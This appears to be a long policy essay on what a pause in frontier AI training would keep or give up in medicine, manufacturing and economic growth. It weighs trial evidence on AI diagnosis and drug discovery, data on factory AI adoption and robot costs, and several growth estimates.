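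A less disputed example comes from Insilico Medicine, a company that uses generative AI. It used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly. In a phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years, and with groups this small, a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase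 3 trial.

Other results have been worse. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that drugs developed with AI tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. One would expect this if AI is better at designing safe molecules than at choosing targets. Few of these drugs have reached human trials, so a handful of results in the next few years could change this pattern.

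### Which years' medicines a pause could change

Suppose a chemist settles on a promising molecule at the end of 2026. The timeline below uses the FDA's ranges for the trials. Where the FDA gives "several months", the quick path uses six months, and the slow path uses a year for phase 1. The timeline also assumes one to three years for laboratory and animal tests and a year for the review.

| Step completed | Quick path | Slow path |
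|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| Phase 1 | Mid-2028 | End of 2030 |
| Phase 2 | End of 2028 | End of 2032 |
| Phase 3 | End of 2029 | End of 2036 |
| Approval | End of 2030 | End of 2037 |

The slow path is probably closer to normal, because the quick one leaves no time between phases to study the results, raise money or recruit patients. Insilico took about five and a half years to get from choosing rentosertib as its candidate, in early 2021, to giving it to the first phase 3 patient. The quick path allows two years for that stretch, and the slow path allows six.

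A pause that began in January 2027 could hardly change which medicines regulators approve up to 2030, because nearly all of those are already in human trials or close to them. New molecules discovered with a stronger model released in 2028 could not have much effect on approvals until 2032 at the earliest, and more likely the mid-to-late 2030s. Any deaths the delay might cause would also fall mostly in those later years, when few people would connect them with the pause.

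Some treatments reach patients faster. Researchers designed the first Covid vaccines in early 2020 and regulators authorised them before the end of the year, because governments paid for development phases to overlap and infections were common enough for trials to show quickly whether the vaccines worked. A stronger AI might also find a new use for an old drug, whose safety doctors already know. Robin, an automated research system, did something like this in 2025 when it identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Researchers would still have to show that the drug works against the new disease, but patients could see a difference between a world with a pause and one without a few years sooner than they would with a new drug.

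The slow steps also limit how much a stronger model could add. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models AI's effect on a research field using the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. In the simplest case, the tasks follow one another and AI speeds up only some of them. If finding a target and designing a molecule take three years and everything afterwards takes eleven, AI that does the first part ten times faster cuts the total from 14 years to 11.3. AI that does it a thousand times faster cuts the total to just over 11 years, which saves less than four more months.

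This arithmetic helps advocates of a pause, but it doesn't account for the quality of drug targets. If stronger models chose much better targets, more drugs would survive phase 2, and patients would have more medicines even though each took just as long to arrive. Nobody has shown that existing models can do this, though their successors might. The same timelines also limit what opponents of a short pause can claim, because a cure that depends on a model nobody has built yet is unlikely to reach pharmacies by 2030 even without a pause.

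Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, object to looking for gains within medicine because they think the main barrier is an economy too small to support transformative medical technology. If so, a pause could harm patients mainly by slowing general growth, and an advocate who defended only the supply of specialised biology models would miss most of the loss. But the harm would take years to reach patients, since an economy has to grow before it can pay for more laboratories and trials.

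### Better care with systems that already exist

Most of what a patient could notice before 2030 would come from better diagnosis and treatment with existing tools. The results that attract the most attention come from simulations, such as Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while general physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, described the work as a step towards medical superintelligence, the goal named in the title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical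 Superintelligence* (2026).

The comparison somewhat favors the AI because specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases as hard as those from the journal, and Microsoft tested neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A real patient may forget a symptom or refuse a test. Microsoft plans to find out more at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

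Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system's accuracy depends heavily on the model inside it and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents adds little in emergencies. A pause would therefore forgo some future improvement in diagnosis, but not the present result. An earlier version of the system, which used OpenAI's o3 model (released in April 2025), scored 85.5% on hard cases from the same journal, compared with about 20% for 21 physicians working without their usual tools. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that even models from 2025 were strong enough to do well on such cases.

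The best evidence from real clinics concerns a much simpler kind of AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, which began in 2021, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that routine or to one in which specialised software first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the software's marks. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with the software and 5.0 without it, according to a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They had 44% fewer readings to do, and false alarms were about as common.

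Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. The investigators also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which a better reading might have caught. In *The Lancet* in 2026, they reported 1.55 of these per thousand women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and it did. It has not shown that fewer women die. The software is older than ChatGPT, so none of the restrictions proposed since 2023 would have prevented this gain.

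AI has an even longer record in colonoscopy. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Eric Topol counts 44 randomised trials in which doctors with AI assistance consistently found more adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. But Topol, an American cardiologist who has long promoted medical AI, found very little evidence that language models improve anyone's health. One exception he mentions is a randomised trial at a single eye centre, where ophthalmologists who used AI reached the right diagnosis 92.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those who did not.

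He also mentions a study of a language model in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Primary care is where most people see a clinician, so it matters to a description of ordinary life under a pause. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In 2025 they reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study did not clearly show that patients were more likely to feel better afterwards. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, as Microsoft did in its own study, so a trial by people without such an interest would be stronger evidence.

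Patients who consult a chatbot by themselves may gain less. In a randomised trial that Topol describes, people worked through ten invented medical situations, and those with help from a language model did not do well. In another test with simulated patients, ChatGPT Health made obvious mistakes about who needed to go to the emergency room. Stanford HAI cites a benchmark on which leading language models made 12 to 15 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases, mostly because they left out something important, such as a critical test. Promising everyone "a doctor in their pocket" during a pause would go well beyond this evidence, but there is some support for tools that check a trained clinician's work.

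Hospitals also report gains from tools that watch for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which every hour of delay matters. At UC San Diego Health, a model monitors more than 150 measurements per patient. After it was introduced, deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, across 6,217 admissions. The Cleveland Clinic reported a fall of 18.7% with another system in 13 hospitals. The hospitals did not randomly assign patients to these tools and may have improved care in other ways at the same time. Still, deaths are a far more convincing measure than scores on simulated cases, and these systems are small, specialised and already running.

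In the invented claim about discharge letters at the start, AI would save each doctor thirty minutes a day. Real figures for similar work are fairly close. Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In a study of 48 physicians at Stanford Health Care, the typical doctor reported saving 20 minutes per half-day of clinic. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, doctors who used a scribe in more than half of their consultations saw 11.3 more patients a month. These doctors may have been unusually keen or busy to begin with, so a health ministry could not assume the same increase for every doctor.

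### Tools that clinics could use and don't

These results show what AI can do in hospitals that have adopted it, but many hospitals never do. About half of Americans have an eye examination in a given year, usually with a photograph of the retina. Since 2018 researchers have trained models to detect signs in these photographs that eye doctors cannot see, including signs of diabetes, heart disease and the risk of Parkinson's disease. Topol estimates that patients could learn their risk of more than fifteen conditions for about a dollar or for nothing. Yet routine medical practice uses none of this, which he blames on payment problems and on having nobody to organise it. AI assistance is not standard in colonoscopy either, even after 44 trials.

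A retinal model that correctly predicts heart disease helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to do something useful they would not have done otherwise, and a false warning can lead to expensive tests and months of worry. Most of the retinal research measures how well models predict disease, not whether patients live longer. The case for AI in colonoscopy is stronger, because doctors can remove a growth as soon as they find it.

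FDA authorisation doesn't prove that a medical device works in practice. The agency authorised 258 AI devices in 2025, bringing the total to 1,357. Most came through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. Researchers who examined the 1,016 authorisations up to the end of 2024 found that only 2.4% of the devices with any clinical study had data from a randomised trial. Stanford HAI also says that authorisation often doesn't lead to use.

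By contrast, doctors rely on some chatbots that have hardly any trials behind them. In a March 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors, 72% used generative AI for something and 35% used it in direct patient care. Generative AI costs little to try and often needs no approval from a hospital committee. Evidence alone apparently doesn't decide what patients get, since clinics neglect some tools that have dozens of trials behind them.

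If a country stopped building stronger models, it would still have years of work putting existing ones to use, and many patients would benefit from that work without any new discovery. A pause might also improve the evidence about these models. Topol complains that by the time researchers publish a test of a language model, its developer has replaced it, so enthusiasts can dismiss a bad result as the fault of an old model. During a pause, the tested model could still be the best one available when the results came out, and a health service could act on them.

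But the backlog also counts against the promise. Clinics have had retinal models for years without using them, and a restriction on training would not give them a reason to start. The obstacles are payment, staff time, liability and habit. An advocate who promises patients these benefits under a pause needs to name a policy that would remove the obstacles, such as a fee for each AI-assisted screening, and someone with the authority to introduce it. A critic can correctly reply that governments could adopt the same policy without a pause and have the stronger models as well. Advocates can therefore present wider use as something patients would keep under a pause, but not as an advantage of pausing.

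### Grading three promises

Advocates can say that breast screening programmes can use existing AI to find at least as many cancers with far less reading by radiologists. This claim is well supported by a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in an ordinary national programme. Results might differ in a country with fewer radiologists, or one where a single radiologist normally reads each image. Advocates should not promise that fewer women will die of breast cancer, at least until researchers have followed the women in the trial for long enough to know.

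"By 2030, clinicians with existing language models will make fewer diagnostic errors in primary care." This promise is plausible because the models do very well on simulated cases, and clinicians who used one in the Kenyan clinics made fewer errors. But the Kenyan study came from the tool's makers and did not clearly show that patients recovered better. The date is the weaker part of the promise because it depends on thousands of clinics buying the tool and on clinicians acting on its warnings. An advocate could strengthen the promise by limiting it to one health service that has already agreed to pay for the tool.

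There is no support for promising that specialised AI will give us a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2035. A drug designed at the end of 2026 might not reach patients until 2037 even if it passed every trial, and more than nine in ten drugs fail. Alzheimer's is also harder than most diseases, because damage to the brain begins 15 to 25 years before symptoms and a prevention trial may have to run for much of that time. Existing models might still help researchers choose patients for such trials, and one of the drugs already in development might slow the disease. An advocate could defend a promise to fund those trials throughout the pause, but should not promise a cure.

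## Stating what factories and the wider economy would still gain

Most AI in factories is small, specialised and older than ChatGPT. A limit on training frontier models would leave it running and let manufacturers build more of it. Advocates of a pause can therefore promise that factories will keep these tools, with little legal risk. It is less clear how much the tools add to output, and whether they would produce enough growth for ordinary people to notice.

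### What AI does in a factory

| Use | How it works | Would a stronger general model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An image model looks for defects in photographs of each part | Little |
| Maintenance forecasts | A model learns which vibrations and temperatures come before a breakdown | Little |
| Scheduling | Software predicts orders and delays, then decides which job runs next | Somewhat, when something unusual happens |
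| Design | Engineers generate and simulate many versions of a part, or have a language model write control programs | Yes |
| Robot control | A model turns camera images and instructions into movements | Yes for varied work, little for repeated movements |

To set up an inspection system, staff label photographs of parts as good or faulty, and an image model learns from them. A camera over the production line then sends the model a picture of every new part. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that image models narrowly beat people on a standard recognition test as early as 2015.

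These models are also tiny. ResNet-50, a widely used one, takes about 8 billion operations to handle an image, and training on that image takes about three times as many. Its usual training goes through 1.28 million images ninety times:

3 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, monitoring would begin at more than three thousand times that amount.

Labelling the photographs costs about the same whether a plant makes a thousand parts or ten million, so large plants gain the most. A workshop that makes small batches to order rarely has enough pictures of any one part to train a model. It might do better with a general model that could spot a fault from a drawing and a written description. Small workshops may lose more from a pause than car plants, unless existing models can already do this well enough.

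### Losses before gains

McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of factories. About 28,500 plants answered for 2021. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that only 22.8% used any AI, and that most of those used it for a small part of their work. When asked what held them back, 43% of plant managers named cost and 28% named difficulty finding a use for it. Only 12% named a lack of expertise, and about 1% named uncertainty about regulations or standards.

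Plants that adopted AI tended to do worse at first. McElheran and colleagues measured total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials. After adjusting for size, industry, management and other technology, they found that plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive. The real early loss may have been larger, because well-run plants tend to adopt new technology first, which should have made AI look better than it was.

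To deal with that bias, the researchers compared plants whose managers did and did not report a lack of AI expertise, assuming that a lack of expertise affected productivity only through the use of AI. They estimated a productivity loss of 44%, but only for plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. Many of these plants had little digital information for AI to learn from. A critic of AI would be wrong to quote the 44% as the usual result. When the researchers followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a loss of around 2%.

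The later results are better. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster in employment, sales and output per worker. Greater use of AI went with 0.8% growth in employment over those four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, output per worker grew about 2% more. Economists call this dip followed by a rise a J-curve. The rise probably looks somewhat too steep because firms that adopted AI and then failed had dropped out of the data.

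The dip has ordinary causes. Software that adjusts a production line has to try new settings, some of which are worse than the old ones, and managers may keep a backup line running until they trust the new one. McElheran and colleagues found that plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses. Many dropped routines that had worked well, such as telling line workers the production targets and reviewing the results with them. The researchers estimate that dropping these routines accounts for roughly half of the older plants' losses.

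The researchers could not tell in which year a typical plant breaks even, but a plant that adopts AI in 2027 could easily look worse in 2028 and better by 2031. An advocate who promises higher factory output in the first two years of a pause has probably picked the period when gains are least likely. The surveys also predate chatbots, so they provide little evidence about language models in factories, which might be quicker to install or might disrupt more of a plant's routines.

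### How much manual work robots could take over by 2030

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and now have about five million. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reports these figures in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of the new robots and the United States almost 38,500, while installations fell in Japan and Germany. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

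Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI, and factories could install many more of them. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, while South Korea has 1,066, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). If every country matched South Korea's rate, the world would have seven times as many robots without any advance in AI. Not every country could, because South Korea makes a lot of cars and electronics, and robots are unusually well suited to making them.

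Some people expect far more. In a public argument about what people would lose under a pause, one optimist predicted that robots would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027. The optimist also predicted that economic growth would pass 5% a year with AI stuck at its 2027 level. The optimist thinks current models are intelligent enough for a fair amount of manual work, and that only ordinary engineering remains. Companies must choose which robots to mass-produce, since robots made in small numbers cost too much, and then train them for particular jobs. Companies now have some reason to wait a year or two, because the models of 2028 may learn new jobs faster, but a pause would remove that reason.

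A critic of pausing replied that, with or without a pause, robots would not fully replace people by 2030 in 10% of the physical tasks that Americans did entirely by hand at the start of 2026. The critic conceded that the prediction might come true if read more loosely. The critic also argued that most pause proposals limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers need too. Robotics depends more on data than on computing power, but companies produce much of that data by simulating robots, which takes a lot of chips.

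Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. For example, a robot that performs well on an assembly line built around it may be useless in a crowded kitchen.

Cost is a much bigger obstacle. Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if prices kept falling at their past rate. That rate is about 3% a year, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. For example, a robot can weld, but automating a welder's whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking the result, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

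The 40-year figure refers to 10% of all work, so it doesn't quite test the optimist's claim. 최 reports that physical tasks take up 46% of working time, so a tenth of manual labour is 4.6% of all work. That is still about fifteen times the share of work in which robots are competitive now.

If a robot's price fell by 3% a year, it would reach about 30% of today's price in forty years. Mass production could cut the price that far sooner. In the 1960s, as McElheran and colleagues recount, the Boston Consulting Group claimed that costs fall by 20 to 30% each time output doubles. At that rate, a 70% fall takes between three and a half and five and a half doublings, or 11 to 44 times as much output. Makers of ordinary factory arms cannot increase output that much by 2030 because they have already built millions, but makers of humanoid robots might, since they have built so few.

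It would also be hard to supply enough robots. About 160 million people work in the United States, so a tenth of manual labour is roughly the work of 7.4 million people. If each robot ran day and night and replaced four of them, the country would need 1.8 million robots. Assuming steady growth between 2026 and 2029, the federation's forecast implies about 2.3 million new industrial robots worldwide from 2027 to 2029. Self-driving vehicles and warehouse robots would add to that, but companies bought only about 250,000 professional service robots of all kinds in 2025. The critic is very probably right about 2030.

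The argument about chips is more evenly balanced. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also predicts robots as capable as a typical worker by around the end of the decade, and says most of the remaining difficulty is in hardware. But it adds that robot software mainly needs more computing power and data, which is a reason to expect a limit on chips to hurt.

The thresholds in Scher and colleagues' treaty would apply to robots too. A company training a new robot model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of images, instructions and movements would use 1.8 × 10²² operations, so it would need the inspectors' approval. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the treaty would ban. General-purpose robots are more likely than inspection cameras to need a model that large. The treaty's final text would also have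 to specify whether hours of simulated practice count towards the limit.

A ban on large training runs would free chips that robot makers could rent for simulation. A limit on training alone might therefore help the makers of small robot models, while a cap on chip production or a halt to building data centres would raise their costs.

### Whether growth could pass 5% a year

For comparison, *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports Anthropic's published scenarios for US output in January 2030. The scenarios start from output of about $30.98 trillion in January 2026, and the yearly growth rates below are calculated from these figures.

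| Scenario | Output in January 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | 2.0% |
| Modest effect | $34.10 trillion | 2.4% |
| Substantial effect | $36.34 trillion | 4.1% |
| Extreme effect | $44.44 trillion | 9.4% |

Growth of 5% would be higher than in the substantial scenario, and under a pause it would have to come from AI that had stopped advancing. Most forecasters expect less than that even if AI keeps advancing. In a survey released in March 2026, the median economist, AI company employee and experienced forecaster each expected growth of about 2.5% a year. The experts expected only about 4% even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030.

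The economist Charles Jones attributes such modest numbers to what he calls weak links. In a simple example, workers do 100 tasks, and every product needs all of them in fixed proportions. Over a year, machines take over two of the tasks and do them at no cost. The workers spread out over the other 98, so each of those tasks gets about 2% more labour and output rises by about 2%. Machines would have to take over five tasks a year for output to grow by 5%.

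*Weak links and limits to economic growth* reports that in Jones's data, which cover about a century, machines took over roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year. Anthropic arrives at a similar figure for robots, which each year have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. Growth above 5% would therefore require automation at about two and a half times its historical speed.

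The old trend may no longer apply. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* argues that it doesn't, because AI systems began about a decade ago to carry what they learn from one task to another. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Both figures assume that AI keeps improving, so an advocate of a pause cannot use either. An optimist would have to make the narrower claim that models from 2027 could still speed up automation for years as companies adapted them. This may well be true of office work. For physical work, the price of robots would limit automation, and better use of old models would lower that price only in part.

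### A growth estimate anyone can redo

A simple formula lets advocates and critics see where they disagree:

Total gain ≈ share of tasks affected × share of firms adopting × labour saving × labour's share of output

The labour saving is the proportion of working time that AI saves on an affected task. Labour's share is the part of the economy's income that goes to workers. The calculation includes it because saving labour does not reduce the cost of machines and buildings. The result is a one-time rise in the level of output, which happens gradually as firms adopt AI.

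Reasonable inputs for language models are available:

- **Tasks affected: 46%.** Anthropic estimates that language models or robots could do about 80% of work by time, and robots 34%. Language models must therefore cover at least the other 46%.
- **Firms adopting: 100%.** Anthropic assumes in an estimate of its own, described below, that every firm will use AI within ten years.
- **Labour saving: 26%.** The same work lists randomised trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, along with some in which AI slowed people down.
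- **Labour's share: 0.64**, again from Anthropic.

0.46 × 1 × 0.26 × 0.64 ≈ 0.077

Output would be 7.7% higher after ten years, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. If only half of firms adopt AI, the gain is 3.8%, or a little under 0.4 points a year. A 3.8% gain would still be worth about $1.2 trillion a year in an economy the size of America's in 2026. None of the inputs requires a stronger model than those already in use, so an advocate of a pause could defend a figure in this range.

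Anthropic's estimate is higher. The company had its model Claude estimate, from 100,000 of its conversations with users, how long each task would have taken with and without AI. It put the average task at about 90 minutes without AI and the time saved at 80%. Researchers matched the conversations to a standard list of work tasks, weighted each task by the wages paid for it and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear. They concluded that models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker for ten years. The gain in total factor productivity, which the simple formula measures, would be about 1.1 points a year.

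The calculation holds the models' abilities fixed, which makes it unusually useful for describing a pause. However, Claude had no data on what people did after the conversation ended, such as checking the answer or fixing its mistakes, and this pushes the result upwards. On software tasks with known completion times, Claude's estimates were only slightly less accurate than developers' own, but this tests estimates of how long a task takes without AI, not how much time AI saves. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result because it sells Claude.

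In January 2026 Anthropic roughly halved its estimate of the productivity gain, to around one percentage point a year, after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when businesses sent Claude work automatically, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of tasks over five hours. It did better in conversations, where people could correct it. Newer models fail less often at long tasks, so a pause that began in 2027 would leave people with better models than this revision assumes.

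Other estimates vary widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the same kind of multiplication and estimated a total gain of less than 0.7% over ten years, about a tenth of the gain worked out above. His labour saving of 27% was almost the same as the one used here, so the difference lies mainly in the share of tasks. He thought AI would profitably take on fewer than 5% of them within the decade. His caution about how slowly firms change has held up better than that figure, which is out of date because newer models can do work that the language models in his evidence could not, and for far less money.

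Estimates from the first half of 2023 are out of date in another way. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists one by Goldman Sachs economists, who expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year, and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who expected 2.8. Both may still prove right, but the economists had seen only the first chatbots. Advocates who want to promise growth from the models of 2027 should use trials of recent models instead.

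### Why use lags behind ability

Adoption is the weakest input in the formula. According to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI, although the share was above 60% in computing and publishing. If a quarter of firms adopt AI and the other inputs stay the same, the total gain is only 1.9%.

A firm that counts as an adopter may use AI for very little. Anthropic found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but that people actually used Claude for 33%. Users also vary in how much time AI saves them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed people who use AI at work. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said that a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults. Some of that gap may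 reflect enthusiasm or the kind of work Anthropic does, but some of it probably reflects skill, which other people could acquire during a pause.

Even where people use AI heavily, the rest of the work can limit how much more they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study of programmers that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. The figures roughly fit a job in which coding is a little over a third of the work. Suppose a release used to take ten days, including 3.6 days of writing code. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, those 3.6 days shrink to 1.3 and the release takes 7.7 days, so a team can finish 30% more releases.

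Anthropic has run into the same limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees built tools to keep track of the agents. The bottleneck reduced the gains but did not cancel them, since the company still produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson.

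In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such limits will spread AI's economic effects over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work, which they consider the slowest part. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came nearly forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines. The J-curve in McElheran and colleagues' data looks like a small version of this.

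If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the models of 2027 would still be adding to growth in the 2040s, and a pause would sacrifice less growth than it seems to. But their argument has a weakness, because an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, can rewrite a company's software, retrain its staff and plan the new factory layout. Stronger agents might do this much faster than people would, and a pause would then slow the spread of AI as well as its progress. Anthropic's experience suggests that a willing company can reorganise within a year or two, though few companies are as willing, and none of the old plants in the Census surveys employed AI developers.

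### Whether AI would keep getting cheaper

Falling prices have been one of the main reasons to expect wider use of AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

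Much of this comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's answers, so it learns to give similar answers with far less computation. A pause would allow some of this work. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations, which Scher and colleagues' treaty permits with approval. Running that model takes about a fifth as much computation per token as running DeepSeek-V3. Prices for a given level of ability could therefore keep falling for some years, until small models matched the best old ones or came as close as the treaty's threshold allowed.

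Other causes of the price decline look less likely to continue. The treaty's limits on research could slow improvements in chips and in methods for running models, and chips freed from training would lower prices only once. Competition would still push prices down, because companies with similar old models could attract customers mainly by charging less. Nobody has estimated how fast prices would fall under all these conditions.

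If a job costs a dollar in 2027 and the price keeps falling 13-fold a year, it costs about a twentieth of a cent in 2030. If the price only halves each year, it costs 12.5 cents. This difference matters little for a discharge letter or a single photograph of a machine part, because the model already costs far less than the person's time. It matters more for agents that work for days, such as one that redesigns a small manufacturer's whole production schedule every night. For robots, the price of the machine matters more than the price of the model.

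## Stating what a pause would give up

Better-read mammograms, cheaper small models and a slow rise in factory output would all be gains under a pause. Listing only these gains is misleading, because people would also have them without a pause. The forgone benefits are whatever further gains people would have had without the pause.

The benefits a pause would give up are harder to describe than those people would keep. The software in the Swedish screening trial has a track record in an ordinary national programme, but a model that nobody has trained has none. Even an honest advocate will therefore tend to write a long list of what people would keep and a short, vague list of what they would lose.

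### Electricity in 1880

Supporters of an AI pause often say that they favour technology and growth and are making a single exception for AI. One critic replies that the exception keeps getting bigger. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. Most inventions and most improvements in living standards would then come from AI. The critic compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but stopping it would have held back most of the others.

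If electricity had been paused in 1880, a list of the benefits people kept could have included the telegraph and some street lamps. Nobody could have counted X-ray machines as a loss, because Wilhelm Röntgen didn't discover X-rays until 1895. Accounts of what an AI pause would give up may all omit the largest losses for the same reason.

The critic's comparison to electricity is a poorer guide to the size of the loss. A five-year halt in 1880 might have left people in 1920 living roughly as people actually lived in 1915, a real loss but a much smaller one than doing without electricity. The critic also assumes AI that can replace workers in general, but robots still cost too much for most physical jobs.

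Readers of the critic's essay objected that electricity never threatened to kill everyone. The critic answers that new technologies have ended whole ways of life before, as farming did for hunter-gatherers, and that the gain was still worth the loss. One reader pointed out that the first farmers expected their own children to benefit from farming.

### Tools that a pause would leave alone

Newton (2026) makes a more immediate version of the argument in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, published in the trade magazine *Medical Economics* in November 2026. Newton complains that neither the executives who want a slowdown nor the president who calls their fears a hoax has asked what happens to patients in the meantime. Newton, who runs a company that assembles patients' records from different hospitals, starts from a Johns Hopkins estimate that diagnostic errors kill or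 permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year.

The article's evidence is the Swedish screening trial and an early-warning system for sepsis, which Johns Hopkins researchers used to monitor 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among the patients it flagged, deaths from sepsis were 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may also have had clearer symptoms or been in better-staffed units, which could explain part of the gap.

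A pause on frontier AI would not take away either tool, so Newton's examples count as retained benefits, and an advocate of a pause could use most of the article. Newton partly anticipates this by asking people who mean only frontier models to say so and "write the carve-out for medicine themselves". That request is fair, because under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty even a model that only processes DNA can be too large to train.

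The 795,000 figure counts all the cases, most of which might occur with or without a pause. To work out what a pause would give up, somebody has to estimate how many more cases stronger models would prevent than existing ones. Suppose that existing models could prevent 10% of cases and the models of 2029 could prevent 25%. A pause would then leave about 119,000 more Americans killed or disabled each year. Both percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the second until the 2029 models exist.

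### What stronger models added in 2026

The clearest recent evidence of how much a few months of progress can add comes from mathematics. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding nonsense. In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed but improved on a long-standing partial result.

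On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

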